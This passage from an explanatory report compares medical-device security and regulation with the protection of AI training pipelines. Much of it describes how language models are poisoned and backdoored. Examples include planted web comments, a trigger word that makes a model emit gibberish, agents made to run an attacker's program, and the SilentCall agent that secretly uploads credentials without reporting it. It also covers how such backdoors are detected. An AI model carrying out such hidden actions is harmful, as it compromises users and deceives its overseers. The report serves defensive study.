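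When the hospital retires the model, it deletes the working copies, including compressed and fine-tuned versions, and closes the accounts the server used. It keeps one copy offline with its hash, in case someone later reports a flaw and the hospital needs to check whether old letters were wrong.

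## Protecting the training pipeline before anything is signed

If a developer signs a model that already contains a backdoor, every later check of the file will still pass. Hospitals have the same problem when a device leaves the factory with behaviour that no buyer would have accepted. Device makers guard against this mainly by recording why each part of a product is there and which test shows that it works. AI developers can keep similar records of how they trained a model, but nobody can read weights the way an engineer reads a patient monitor's code, so the records are weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

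### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that shows a patient's heart rhythm, blood oxygen and other vital signs. While testing Contec's proposed fixes for a flaw that a researcher had reported, CISA looked into odd network traffic. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), published on 30 January, reports that the monitor's software tried to connect to a fixed internet address registered to a university. If a particular file was there, the monitor would copy the whole remote folder over its own programs, without checking a signature or recording what had changed. It also tried to send patient data to the same address whenever it started up.

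CISA thought the suspicious code was very unlikely to be an update feature, because normal update features check files and track versions. One of Contec's trial patches left the network connection off at start-up, but the code turned it back on. In its tests, the agency saw the monitor try to contact the address but never saw a response from the university's end.

The security company Claroty bought a monitor, removed the memory chip and found the same code. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the code was probably bad design. Contec's manuals give the address with instructions to assign it to the hospital's own central monitoring computer, which keeps the data inside the hospital. Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so a monitor on a network set up differently would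 try to connect to that address on the open internet. Claroty could trigger the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was starting, and found no file server at the address.

Claroty's explanation seems better. Carelessness can also explain missing signature checks and version records, and a secret address would be unlikely to appear in a manual. The code was dangerous either way, because anyone who controlled the address, or imitated it on a hospital's network, could replace the monitor's software. Claroty had demonstrated this at a conference in 2022 by faking a patient's vital signs. CISA rated the flaws 9.3 out of 10 in its advisory.

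In July 2025 Contec issued a patch that removed networking, so staff can read a patched monitor only at the bedside. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) reports no known injuries or attacks. In May 2026 Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cited the case when asking the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before Section 524B took effect.

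### How a device maker traces a requirement to a test

Medical device manufacturers must run a quality system, a set of written procedures for designing, buying, building and checking their products. Since February 2026, the US rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer must assess its suppliers and check what they deliver, with more care where a bad part could hurt a patient. It must also keep design records of what the product should do, how the engineers made it do that, and how they know it works.

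Engineers usually connect these records in a table called a traceability matrix. For an infusion pump, one row might begin with the requirement that the pump reject any update without a valid signature. The row then lists the part of the software that checks signatures, the test that sends the pump an unsigned file, and the result. If the engineers later change that code, they can look up which tests to repeat.

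A test of that requirement would have caught the missing signature check in the Contec monitor. But a manufacturer could pass every test in the table and still ship a function that serves no requirement. To find such a function, a reviewer has to go through the code and check which requirement each function serves. A routine that overwrites the monitor's programs from an unexplained address ought to stand out in that review.

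The system depends on the manufacturer's honesty, since a company that wanted a backdoor would be unlikely to document it. Resellers are also a weak point. Epsimed sold the same monitor under its own name as the MN-120, and such a reseller has to get the design records from its supplier or examine the software itself.

### Data collection

A training pipeline also has suppliers, most of whom don't know they are suppliers. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where an attacker can publish whatever they like.

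Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and users have to download the files themselves. An attacker can buy addresses that have expired and put different files there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats an estimate that doing this for 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, would cost about $60. A dataset's publisher can include a hash of each file so that users can reject any that have changed, but this also excludes files with harmless edits.

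An attacker can also write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they put their own comments into stored copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that also passed the filters for language and quality. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

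3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts automatically. The true number could be higher, because spam filters on live websites would stop some comments, and the researchers tested only one set of data filters. Advertisements did not work, because their text never appears in the page that the crawler saves.

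Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing each page with an older copy to find newly added text. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In the study, rewriting removed strange-looking poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

### The 250-document study

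*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as such a share, often 0.1%, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

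The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, as is normal. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

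The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the rise ended above 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

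Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained existing models to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The gibberish attack is about the simplest possible, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any further training. They didn't test whether it survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones. So although the study is good evidence that a bigger dataset doesn't dilute poison, it is only weak evidence that 250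 web pages could make a current commercial model do something dangerous.

### Hidden commands and larger doses

Two 2026 studies tested more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an attacker could make a model working as an agent on a user's computer download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through three stages of clean fine-tuning.

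The backdoor survived, and it worked more often in larger models. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to slip into the conversation.

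Most of the successful poison looked like dull technical writing. The documents were written as changelogs or forum answers, and stated that a certain path called for a certain command. They worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and they are also harder for a filter to spot.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) attacked the fine-tuning stage instead. The agent worked normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, it still did its work but also uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. Across 161 training runs with varying numbers of clean and poisoned examples, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The 250-document study found the same pattern, but this attack took far more poisoned examples.

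| Study | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | Fewer than 750 | Failed |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | About 1,000 or more | Usually worked |
| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger | Run a downloaded program | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
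| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger | Run a downloaded program | About 500,000 | Worked on 20% of prompts |

The last two rows come from single training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the amount of poisoned data needed clearly depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and 250 is not a general threshold.

The findings for larger models conflict. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor got stronger with size. Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models prefer one brand to another, found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the preference shifted by 19 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 after fine-tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, where a brand preference appears, but never on the backdoor's trigger. Neither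 team trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters.

### Labels

Developers often pay people to write example answers for a model or to choose the better of two answers. A dishonest worker could approve bad answers whenever a trigger phrase appears. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that such poisoned preferences can train a model to comply with any harmful request that includes the phrase. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could get into a contractor's workforce, but that how practical this is has been studied less than web poisoning.

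A developer can use ordinary controls, such as giving the same item to two people who don't know each other, mixing in items with known answers, limiting how much any one person labels, and recording who labelled what. Checking a random 1% of the work would catch a lazy worker but could easily miss a careful attacker. If someone poisons 250 labels out of 100,000, a 1% sample will contain two or three on average, and the reviewer still has to notice something wrong.

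### Training code and the packages it uses

Model training code depends on hundreds of third-party software packages, and attackers have repeatedly taken over packages that AI developers use.

- In December 2024 attackers got a cryptocurrency miner into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for image recognition. They abused the automated system that builds the package, so the public source code looked clean.
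- In August 2025 malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, searched programmers' machines for passwords and keys and posted them publicly. The malware used AI coding assistants already on the machines to help with the search.
- In March 2026 two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling different companies' models, collected cloud credentials and other secrets. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data written by experts, said the attack had affected it.

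Nobody seems to have reported that any of these attacks altered a model's weights. The attackers mostly wanted money or credentials. But someone who steals the right cloud credentials can log in as a member of staff and edit a dataset or checkpoint, and the storage system will record the change as normal work.

The malicious releases were available for hours or a few days at most, so a developer that waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided all of them. That developer would also get security fixes a week late, so it would need an exception for releases that repair a known flaw. Training machines also should not have unrestricted internet access, which makes it harder for a malicious package to send data out or fetch further instructions.

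A developer can apply the traceability used for medical devices to training code almost unchanged. Each change should have an author, a reason, a second person's approval and a test, and the training cluster should reject code that lacks any of these. In the Ultralytics case, a reviewer who read only the source code would have found nothing, so the developer also has to build important packages itself or compare the published package with the source.

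### Checkpoints

A large training run can last for months and produce hundreds of checkpoints. Any of them could become the starting point for the next stage, and an intruder with write access to the storage could replace one.

The training program can sign each checkpoint when saving it, and the next job can check the signature before loading the file. The storage should also block overwriting of existing checkpoints, so that even an administrator can't replace one without leaving a trace. If every researcher's account can use the signing key, an attacker who steals one account can sign a tampered checkpoint.

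A malicious training program would sign its own alterations, so the developer would still have to repeat part of the training on clean machines to find them. The two results should be very close but often won't be identical, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order. A small, deliberate change could be mistaken for this normal variation. Repeating even 1% of a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million, so developers will probably repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches.

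### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to inspect, at least partly. Every poisoned conversation in *SilentCall* contained an upload to the same storage address, so counting repeated commands would have exposed the attack to anyone who had the data. A more careful attacker could vary the address, but would probably need more examples to teach the same behaviour.

In that study, however, the attacker was the model's publisher, and the model's users never see the training data. They are in the same position as a hospital that buys a relabelled monitor. They can require the publisher's training records as a condition of buying, but a dishonest publisher will provide false ones. They would then have to examine the finished model or watch what it does.

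### Medical devices that contain AI

A manufacturer that builds AI into a medical device has to secure both the device and the model. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed threats such manufacturers should consider, including data poisoning, model theft, inputs altered to cause a wrong result, and leaks of training data. It asked them to describe how they protect their data and to test the device with malformed inputs. In 2025, AAMI, a US body that writes device standards, published CR515, a consensus report on security threats specific to machine learning. A consensus report is advice and carries less weight than a full standard.

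Alber and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 why poisoning is a particular worry in medicine. They replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests but were more likely to repeat harmful claims. The researchers also had a program compare the models' answers with a database of established medical facts, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content. This defence is useful, but it only works in fields where established facts have been recorded.

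Recalls of these devices have so far concerned ordinary faults. Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA had been affected by a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were a leading cause. A poisoned device would also give wrong diagnoses, so recall records would not reveal tampering unless the manufacturer had looked for it.

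Makers of narrow devices have one big advantage over developers of general-purpose models: they can trace and check all their training data. A program that finds bleeding in brain scans might learn from 20,000 scans supplied by a dozen hospitals under contract. The manufacturer can record which hospital each scan came from and which radiologist labelled it, and can pay a second radiologist to read them all. At five minutes a scan, that would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Nobody could check a large part of the web this way. The manufacturer loses the advantage if it builds its program on someone else's general-purpose model.

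### What training records can and cannot settle

Suppose a developer learns in June that somebody planted 250 documents in a dataset it used in March. Without records, it can't tell which of its models trained on them. If it recorded the datasets used in each training run in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), it can list the affected models the same day. If it also recorded the order in which the training program read the documents, it may not have to retrain those models from scratch.

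In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor. If the 250 documents were scattered evenly, the model had trained on about 100 of them 40% of the way through the run. The developer could return to the checkpoint from that point, delete the remaining poisoned documents and continue, which would save 40% of the cost of a new run. This is risky because the threshold comes from an attack that made smaller models output gibberish, so a cautious developer would go back further.

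The records help much less when nobody has reported a problem. The entry for a poisoned comment would give the page's address and the date of the crawl, but not who wrote the comment, so it would look normal.

The device maker's other tool, working backwards from the product to the requirements, fails almost completely for AI models. A developer can require that its model never upload a user's credentials and can test for that in thousands of situations, but it can't trace each weight to a requirement. CISA and Claroty disagreed about why the Contec code existed, but they largely agreed on what it did because both could read it. Two teams examining a suspicious model would struggle to agree even on what it does.

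### Looking for backdoors in finished models

Standard tests are no use for detecting backdoors because they measure average behaviour, which a good backdoor does not change. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their poisoned agents through 18 benchmarks and could not tell them from agents fine-tuned on clean data.

Some specialised methods do much better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies partly on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When given only the formatting symbols that normally begin a conversation, such a model may reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments of this text for any that make the model focus its attention on them and give nearly the same answer every time.

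Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors added, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. Even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work, since a rate of 1% would flag more than 30,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code would be harder to catch.

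*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoor trained for the study. Its own method trains a second model, believed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The study ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the groups related to the backdoor came first. One backdoored model scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order, but another scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17.

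This gives an investigator a short list of topics to look into, which is valuable when nobody knows the trigger. But the researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, reasonably assuming that any large collection would contain a few. If the trigger were more unusual, there might be no group close to it. A clean model would also have a top ten, so a person still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

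Pallakonda and colleagues tried two ways of examining the weights of their credential-stealing agents. First, they increased the randomness of the agents' answers until the agents made the hidden upload without its trigger. At the highest setting, this happened on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, and never with a clean model. However, they knew what upload to look for, which a real investigator would not. Second, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the base model. The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones trained the same way, but an investigator would need to know the training recipe and repeat it to make this comparison.

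Research into how known backdoors work inside a model is further along. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that certain internal features of 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. Some of these features only detected the trigger, while others produced the backdoor's behaviour, so switching off only the detecting features would leave the backdoor working. Because the researchers already had the triggers, the work should be more useful for disabling a backdoor that a developer has found than for checking whether a model has one.

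Theory also gives reason to doubt that a perfect scanner is possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can add a backdoor that no practical amount of querying the model will find. For some simple kinds of model, it proves that even someone with the weights could not find the backdoor. The second proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, and real attackers may be less careful than the proofs assume. Still, a clean scan shows only that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

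Checking each action an agent takes may be more practical than certifying its model. Pallakonda and colleagues put a small program in front of their agent to screen every command, with a language model to judge the doubtful ones. It blocked every malicious upload, but these were all the same upload in different conversations, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. It also wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate commands, or about 17 a day for an agent that issues 1,000, and added about half a second per command. Hu and colleagues also recommend limiting what an agent may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks don't help with a model that only gives advice, because a wrong dose in a poisoned answer looks like any other sentence.

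## Rules, enforcement and the strength of the attacker

Device makers keep component lists, accept researchers' reports and issue patches partly because US law now requires them to, while AI developers mostly do these things by choice. A legal duty does little unless someone checks that companies meet it, and one designed to stop criminals may be too weak for a company whose model a foreign intelligence service wants to alter.

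### Section 524B

Congress passed Section 524B in December 2022, and it took effect the following March. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software that the manufacturer installed or approved, can connect to the internet, and have technical features that an attacker might exploit. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the FDA reads this definition broadly, so a device with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth counts even if nobody connects it to a network.

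A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, an SBOM, and processes for keeping the device "and related systems" secure, including the release of patches. The phrase "related systems" matters for tampering because it can include the server that sends out updates, which makes the manufacturer responsible for the security of the update network too.

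The FDA can enforce this before and after a device goes on sale. Since October 2023 it has been able to turn away an application that lacks the required security information without reviewing the rest. If the application is complete but the security is poor, the agency can refuse permission to sell the device for that reason alone. Once the device is on sale, a manufacturer that stops maintaining its security processes commits a prohibited act under the law, and the government can take it to court.

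Section 524B requires a manufacturer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its device is secure, backed by processes that a reviewer can examine. It does not require proof that the device has no flaws, which nobody could provide. A law on AI training could take the same approach, since nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor either.

### Advice that companies find hard to ignore

The FDA's February 2026 guidance explains how to satisfy the law but is not itself law. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required".

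The guidance also applies to more products than Section 524B does. It covers devices whose software can't connect to anything, devices that doctors are still testing on patients, and simple devices that need no application before sale. For these devices, its security recommendations are only advice.

In practice, a manufacturer that ignores the advice takes a commercial risk. Morgan Lewis warns that poor documentation can delay a device's release. Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are similar to an older one, but matching the older device's security may no longer be enough if new threats have appeared since.

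The binding rules on quality systems also cover security, and the FDA treats poor security as a possible failure of a manufacturer's quality system. This gives the government a way to act against products that went on sale before Section 524B existed.

### The Illumina settlement

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a case about machines it sold to US government agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company had knowingly left security out of the software's design and later monitoring, had not given its security staff enough support, and had not properly corrected design features that created flaws. The department also alleged that Illumina had falsely told customers that the software met recognised security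 standards.

The case rested on the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that make false claims to get government money. The law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A former Illumina director brought this case and received $1.9 million. Morgan Lewis points out that she relied on the older quality system rules, not on Section 524B.

The settlement did not establish that Illumina did anything wrong. The company denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. The payment was small, at roughly 0.2% of the company's yearly sales of more than $4 billion.

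Still, the case shows that a security promise can cost a company money even without a break-in. The Justice Department did not mention one in its announcement. The case concerned the difference between what Illumina allegedly told its customers and what it did. The False Claims Act is not limited to medical products, so an AI company that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about how it protected the weights could face a similar case. The government would have to show that the lie mattered to the sale. It would also probably need an insider to come forward, because outsiders rarely see how a training cluster works.

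### Recalls for security flaws

Hospitals use IntelePACS, made by Intelerad, to store and view medical images. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November that a flaw could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, change or delete patients' studies, and lock out staff. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on patches.

The FDA put the recall in Class 2, the middle of its three classes, which it uses when a product may cause temporary or reversible harm or when serious harm is unlikely. Users seldom have to return a product under this kind of recall. Hospitals could keep using IntelePACS if they limited who could access it.

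Official records show the same approach in other cases. GE Healthcare issued a correction for several image viewers because somebody could discover the service login and then "potentially manipulate patient data", as the FDA put it. In July 2026 the company issued another for a security flaw in its Portrait Core Services software. The FDA gave software design as the cause of both corrections.

The FDA can also prompt a recall without ordering one. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1150-2026* (2026), a copy of the agency's data, shows that EDAN began recalling a central monitoring system in October 2025 after the FDA wrote to it about possible security problems. The record classes the recall as voluntary, though the letter must have made it hard for EDAN to refuse.

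AI developers have no equivalent public record. If a developer quietly replaces a model that somebody tampered with, customers may never learn that the old version gave them bad answers. With little effort, developers could publish a short notice of each such correction, listing the affected versions and dates, so that customers would know which past answers to check.

### Whether the rules cover the common flaws

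*Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* (Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues, 2025) compares the FDA's guidance with its European counterpart, which an advisory group of member states wrote. Neither document is binding. The researchers rated how well each one covered a checklist of 73 security requirements they had drawn from established standards.

They then checked the guidance against the ten most common weaknesses in medical devices, which come from Bracciale and colleagues' study of hospital purchases. The FDA's guidance covered three of the ten only implicitly, and the European guidance five.

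| Common weakness | What it can allow | Covered only by implication in |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed information | A stranger reads data or technical details | Both |
| Poor checking of inputs | A malformed message makes the device misbehave | Both |
| Uploads of dangerous files | An attacker puts a program on the device | Both |
| Credentials built into the software | Anyone who finds them can log in | European guidance |
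| Badly protected credentials | An attacker steals a login | European guidance |

The European document tells manufacturers not to build passwords into their software. It doesn't mention other credentials, such as cryptographic keys, so a manufacturer could follow the wording and still build in a key that an attacker could use.

Ostermann and colleagues also examined ten serious flaws from US government advisories and concluded that following either document would help prevent most of them. This test is generous because it counts a flaw as covered if the guidance mentions the right precaution, whether or not manufacturers would have taken it or carried it out well. The study predates the February 2026 reissue, but the gaps probably remain because the reissue mainly updated references to the quality rules.

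Neither document added to the coverage of supply chain security, one of the gaps the researchers found across a device's life. An AI developer that copied either document would therefore get little help with the suppliers of its training data and software packages.

### Cost, paperwork and devices already sold

Critics of the guidance say that it raises costs without making devices safer. Ostermann and colleagues report a complaint that such documents are too superficial to be of much practical use, and their own counts give that complaint some support. About a quarter of the requirements in the European document, and a fifth of those in the FDA's, concern documentation or instructions for users. The European document covers user instructions in great detail but is vague about what the device itself must do.

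A regulator who can't inspect every line of code needs documents to check. An SBOM is paperwork, but it also lets a hospital find out whether its devices contain a software component with a newly discovered flaw, as happened with Log4j. The critics' stronger complaint is that the requirements are vague, and they seem right about that. Vague guidance can leave companies unsure what they have to do. For example, the European guidance only recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the product, but the private bodies that approve devices in the EU often treat the tests as compulsory.

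Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules are worth their cost. There is no good estimate of what Section 524B costs a manufacturer or how many harmful flaws it has prevented. A small company with one product probably pays much more per device than a large one, because it must spread the cost of the same processes over fewer sales.

The law also does little for equipment that hospitals already own. A manufacturer generally needs no new application for an old device it doesn't change. A major change may require one, and the old hardware may be unable to meet the new standard. Morgan Lewis notes that the law has no exception for such devices and that the FDA did not promise leniency in its 2025 guidance. This could discourage manufacturers from improving old products.

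The law does not help a hospital whose pumps have ten years of use left. Its defenders can answer that it was meant to stop the problem from growing, and that hospitals will eventually replace their old devices. The government can use older laws in the meantime, as it did with Illumina, but those don't help that hospital either.

This weakness would be less serious for hosted AI models, which developers replace far more often than hospitals replace pumps. A rule that applied only to new models would soon cover most of what a large developer serves, but not open models that people had already downloaded.

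### What binds AI developers

AI developers face a mixture of voluntary standards, one broad European duty, and proposals.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" for AI, each of which would adapt a selection of these controls to one situation, such as developing a model or running an agent. NIST wants the overlays to protect integrity as well as confidentiality, so they should cover tampering. Private companies don't have to use the overlays, though a customer could require them to in a contract.

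The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this requirement, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. The Act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. The code concentrates on theft and unauthorised release, though it also covers sabotage by insiders.

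The Act is clearer about tampering in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Developers of these systems must, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

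The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

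*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it the closest to the FDA's system. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

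| Arrangement | Binding? | Who checks? | Does it cover tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes, for new connected devices | The FDA | Yes, as part of device security |
| FDA guidance of 2026 | No | FDA reviewers use it when they assess applications | Yes |
| NIST overlays for AI | No, for private companies | The company, or a customer that insists | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes | The AI Office | Partly, with more attention to theft |
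| White House Accord | No | Auditors that the companies hire | Unclear until the standards appear |
| Bills in Congress | Not yet law | A new federal regulator | Unclear, since their main concern is dangerous models |

Approval before release would work less well for AI than for devices if the regulator looked only at the finished model, because a model with a hidden backdoor could pass every test. Regulators would learn more by examining the training process, much as the FDA examines a manufacturer's procedures. An auditor could pick a checkpoint at random and ask the company to show which data and code produced it, who approved each change, and whether the signatures match. A company that couldn't answer within a day or two would probably also struggle to investigate a real attack.

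Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit pays them. Manufacturers also pay the private bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, but public authorities appoint and supervise those bodies. The accord would be more convincing if somebody other than the companies could reject an auditor.

### Criminals, opportunists and states

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA gives examples of why security matters, including WannaCry, the URGENT/11 and SweynTooth flaws, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. WannaCry and the hospital attack were criminal attacks not aimed mainly at medical devices, while URGENT/11 and SweynTooth are sets of flaws that researchers reported. None involves a long operation to secretly alter one particular product.

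That set of threats is sensible for most devices. A state could tamper with an insulin pump to kill one person, but it has other ways to do that. A leading AI company's model is a more valuable target because thousands of businesses and perhaps some governments rely on it, and its developer may use it to write code and do research.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and bribery of staff. RAND estimated how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

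| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
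| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Good medical device practice probably falls around RAND's levels 2 and 3. This is an inference, since RAND did not grade devices, and a company can be strong in one area and weak in another. An AI company that followed device practice perfectly might therefore keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

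The budgets may also be out of date. RAND set them before the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network cheaply and without help. If an AI agent can do part of the work of ten specialists, a small gang could reach a higher level than its staff and money suggest. AI is less useful for bribing an engineer or getting past a guard, so the gap between gangs and states should close more slowly for those kinds of attack.

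Not every model needs level 5. A shop's chatbot is unlikely to interest an intelligence service, and a published model has no secret weights to steal. There also seems to be no public case of a state altering a leading model's weights, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because such an operation would be designed to stay hidden.

### Measures that take years to build

In March 2026 a non-profit group published the first draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue, like the overlays NIST proposed. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although the draft states that this doesn't mean they endorse it. The standard is voluntary, and nobody checks whether a company follows it.

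The paper begins with measures that a company can't add quickly. A secure building may take years to plan and construct. Chip makers need years to add new protections to a processor, so an AI company has to ask for them during the chip's design. Vetting staff thoroughly also requires people and procedures that most companies lack.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within about six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of this, and predicts that on the present course AI will automate AI research before companies are ready. The group exists to promote the standard, so it has a reason to stress urgency. But the argument for starting early doesn't depend on the exact date, because a company that waits for clear evidence of a state attack will have no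 time left to build defenses.

Under the draft, the company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and engineers could not experiment by typing in commands as they normally do. AI-written experiments would run elsewhere on the closed network, with limited privileges.

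These restrictions would slow researchers down and might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. A company would be foolish to accept them for a model of modest value. For a model that can do much of the company's own research, whether to accept them depends on how likely the company thinks an attack by a state is and how much a few months' delay would hurt it.

### Theft first, tampering second

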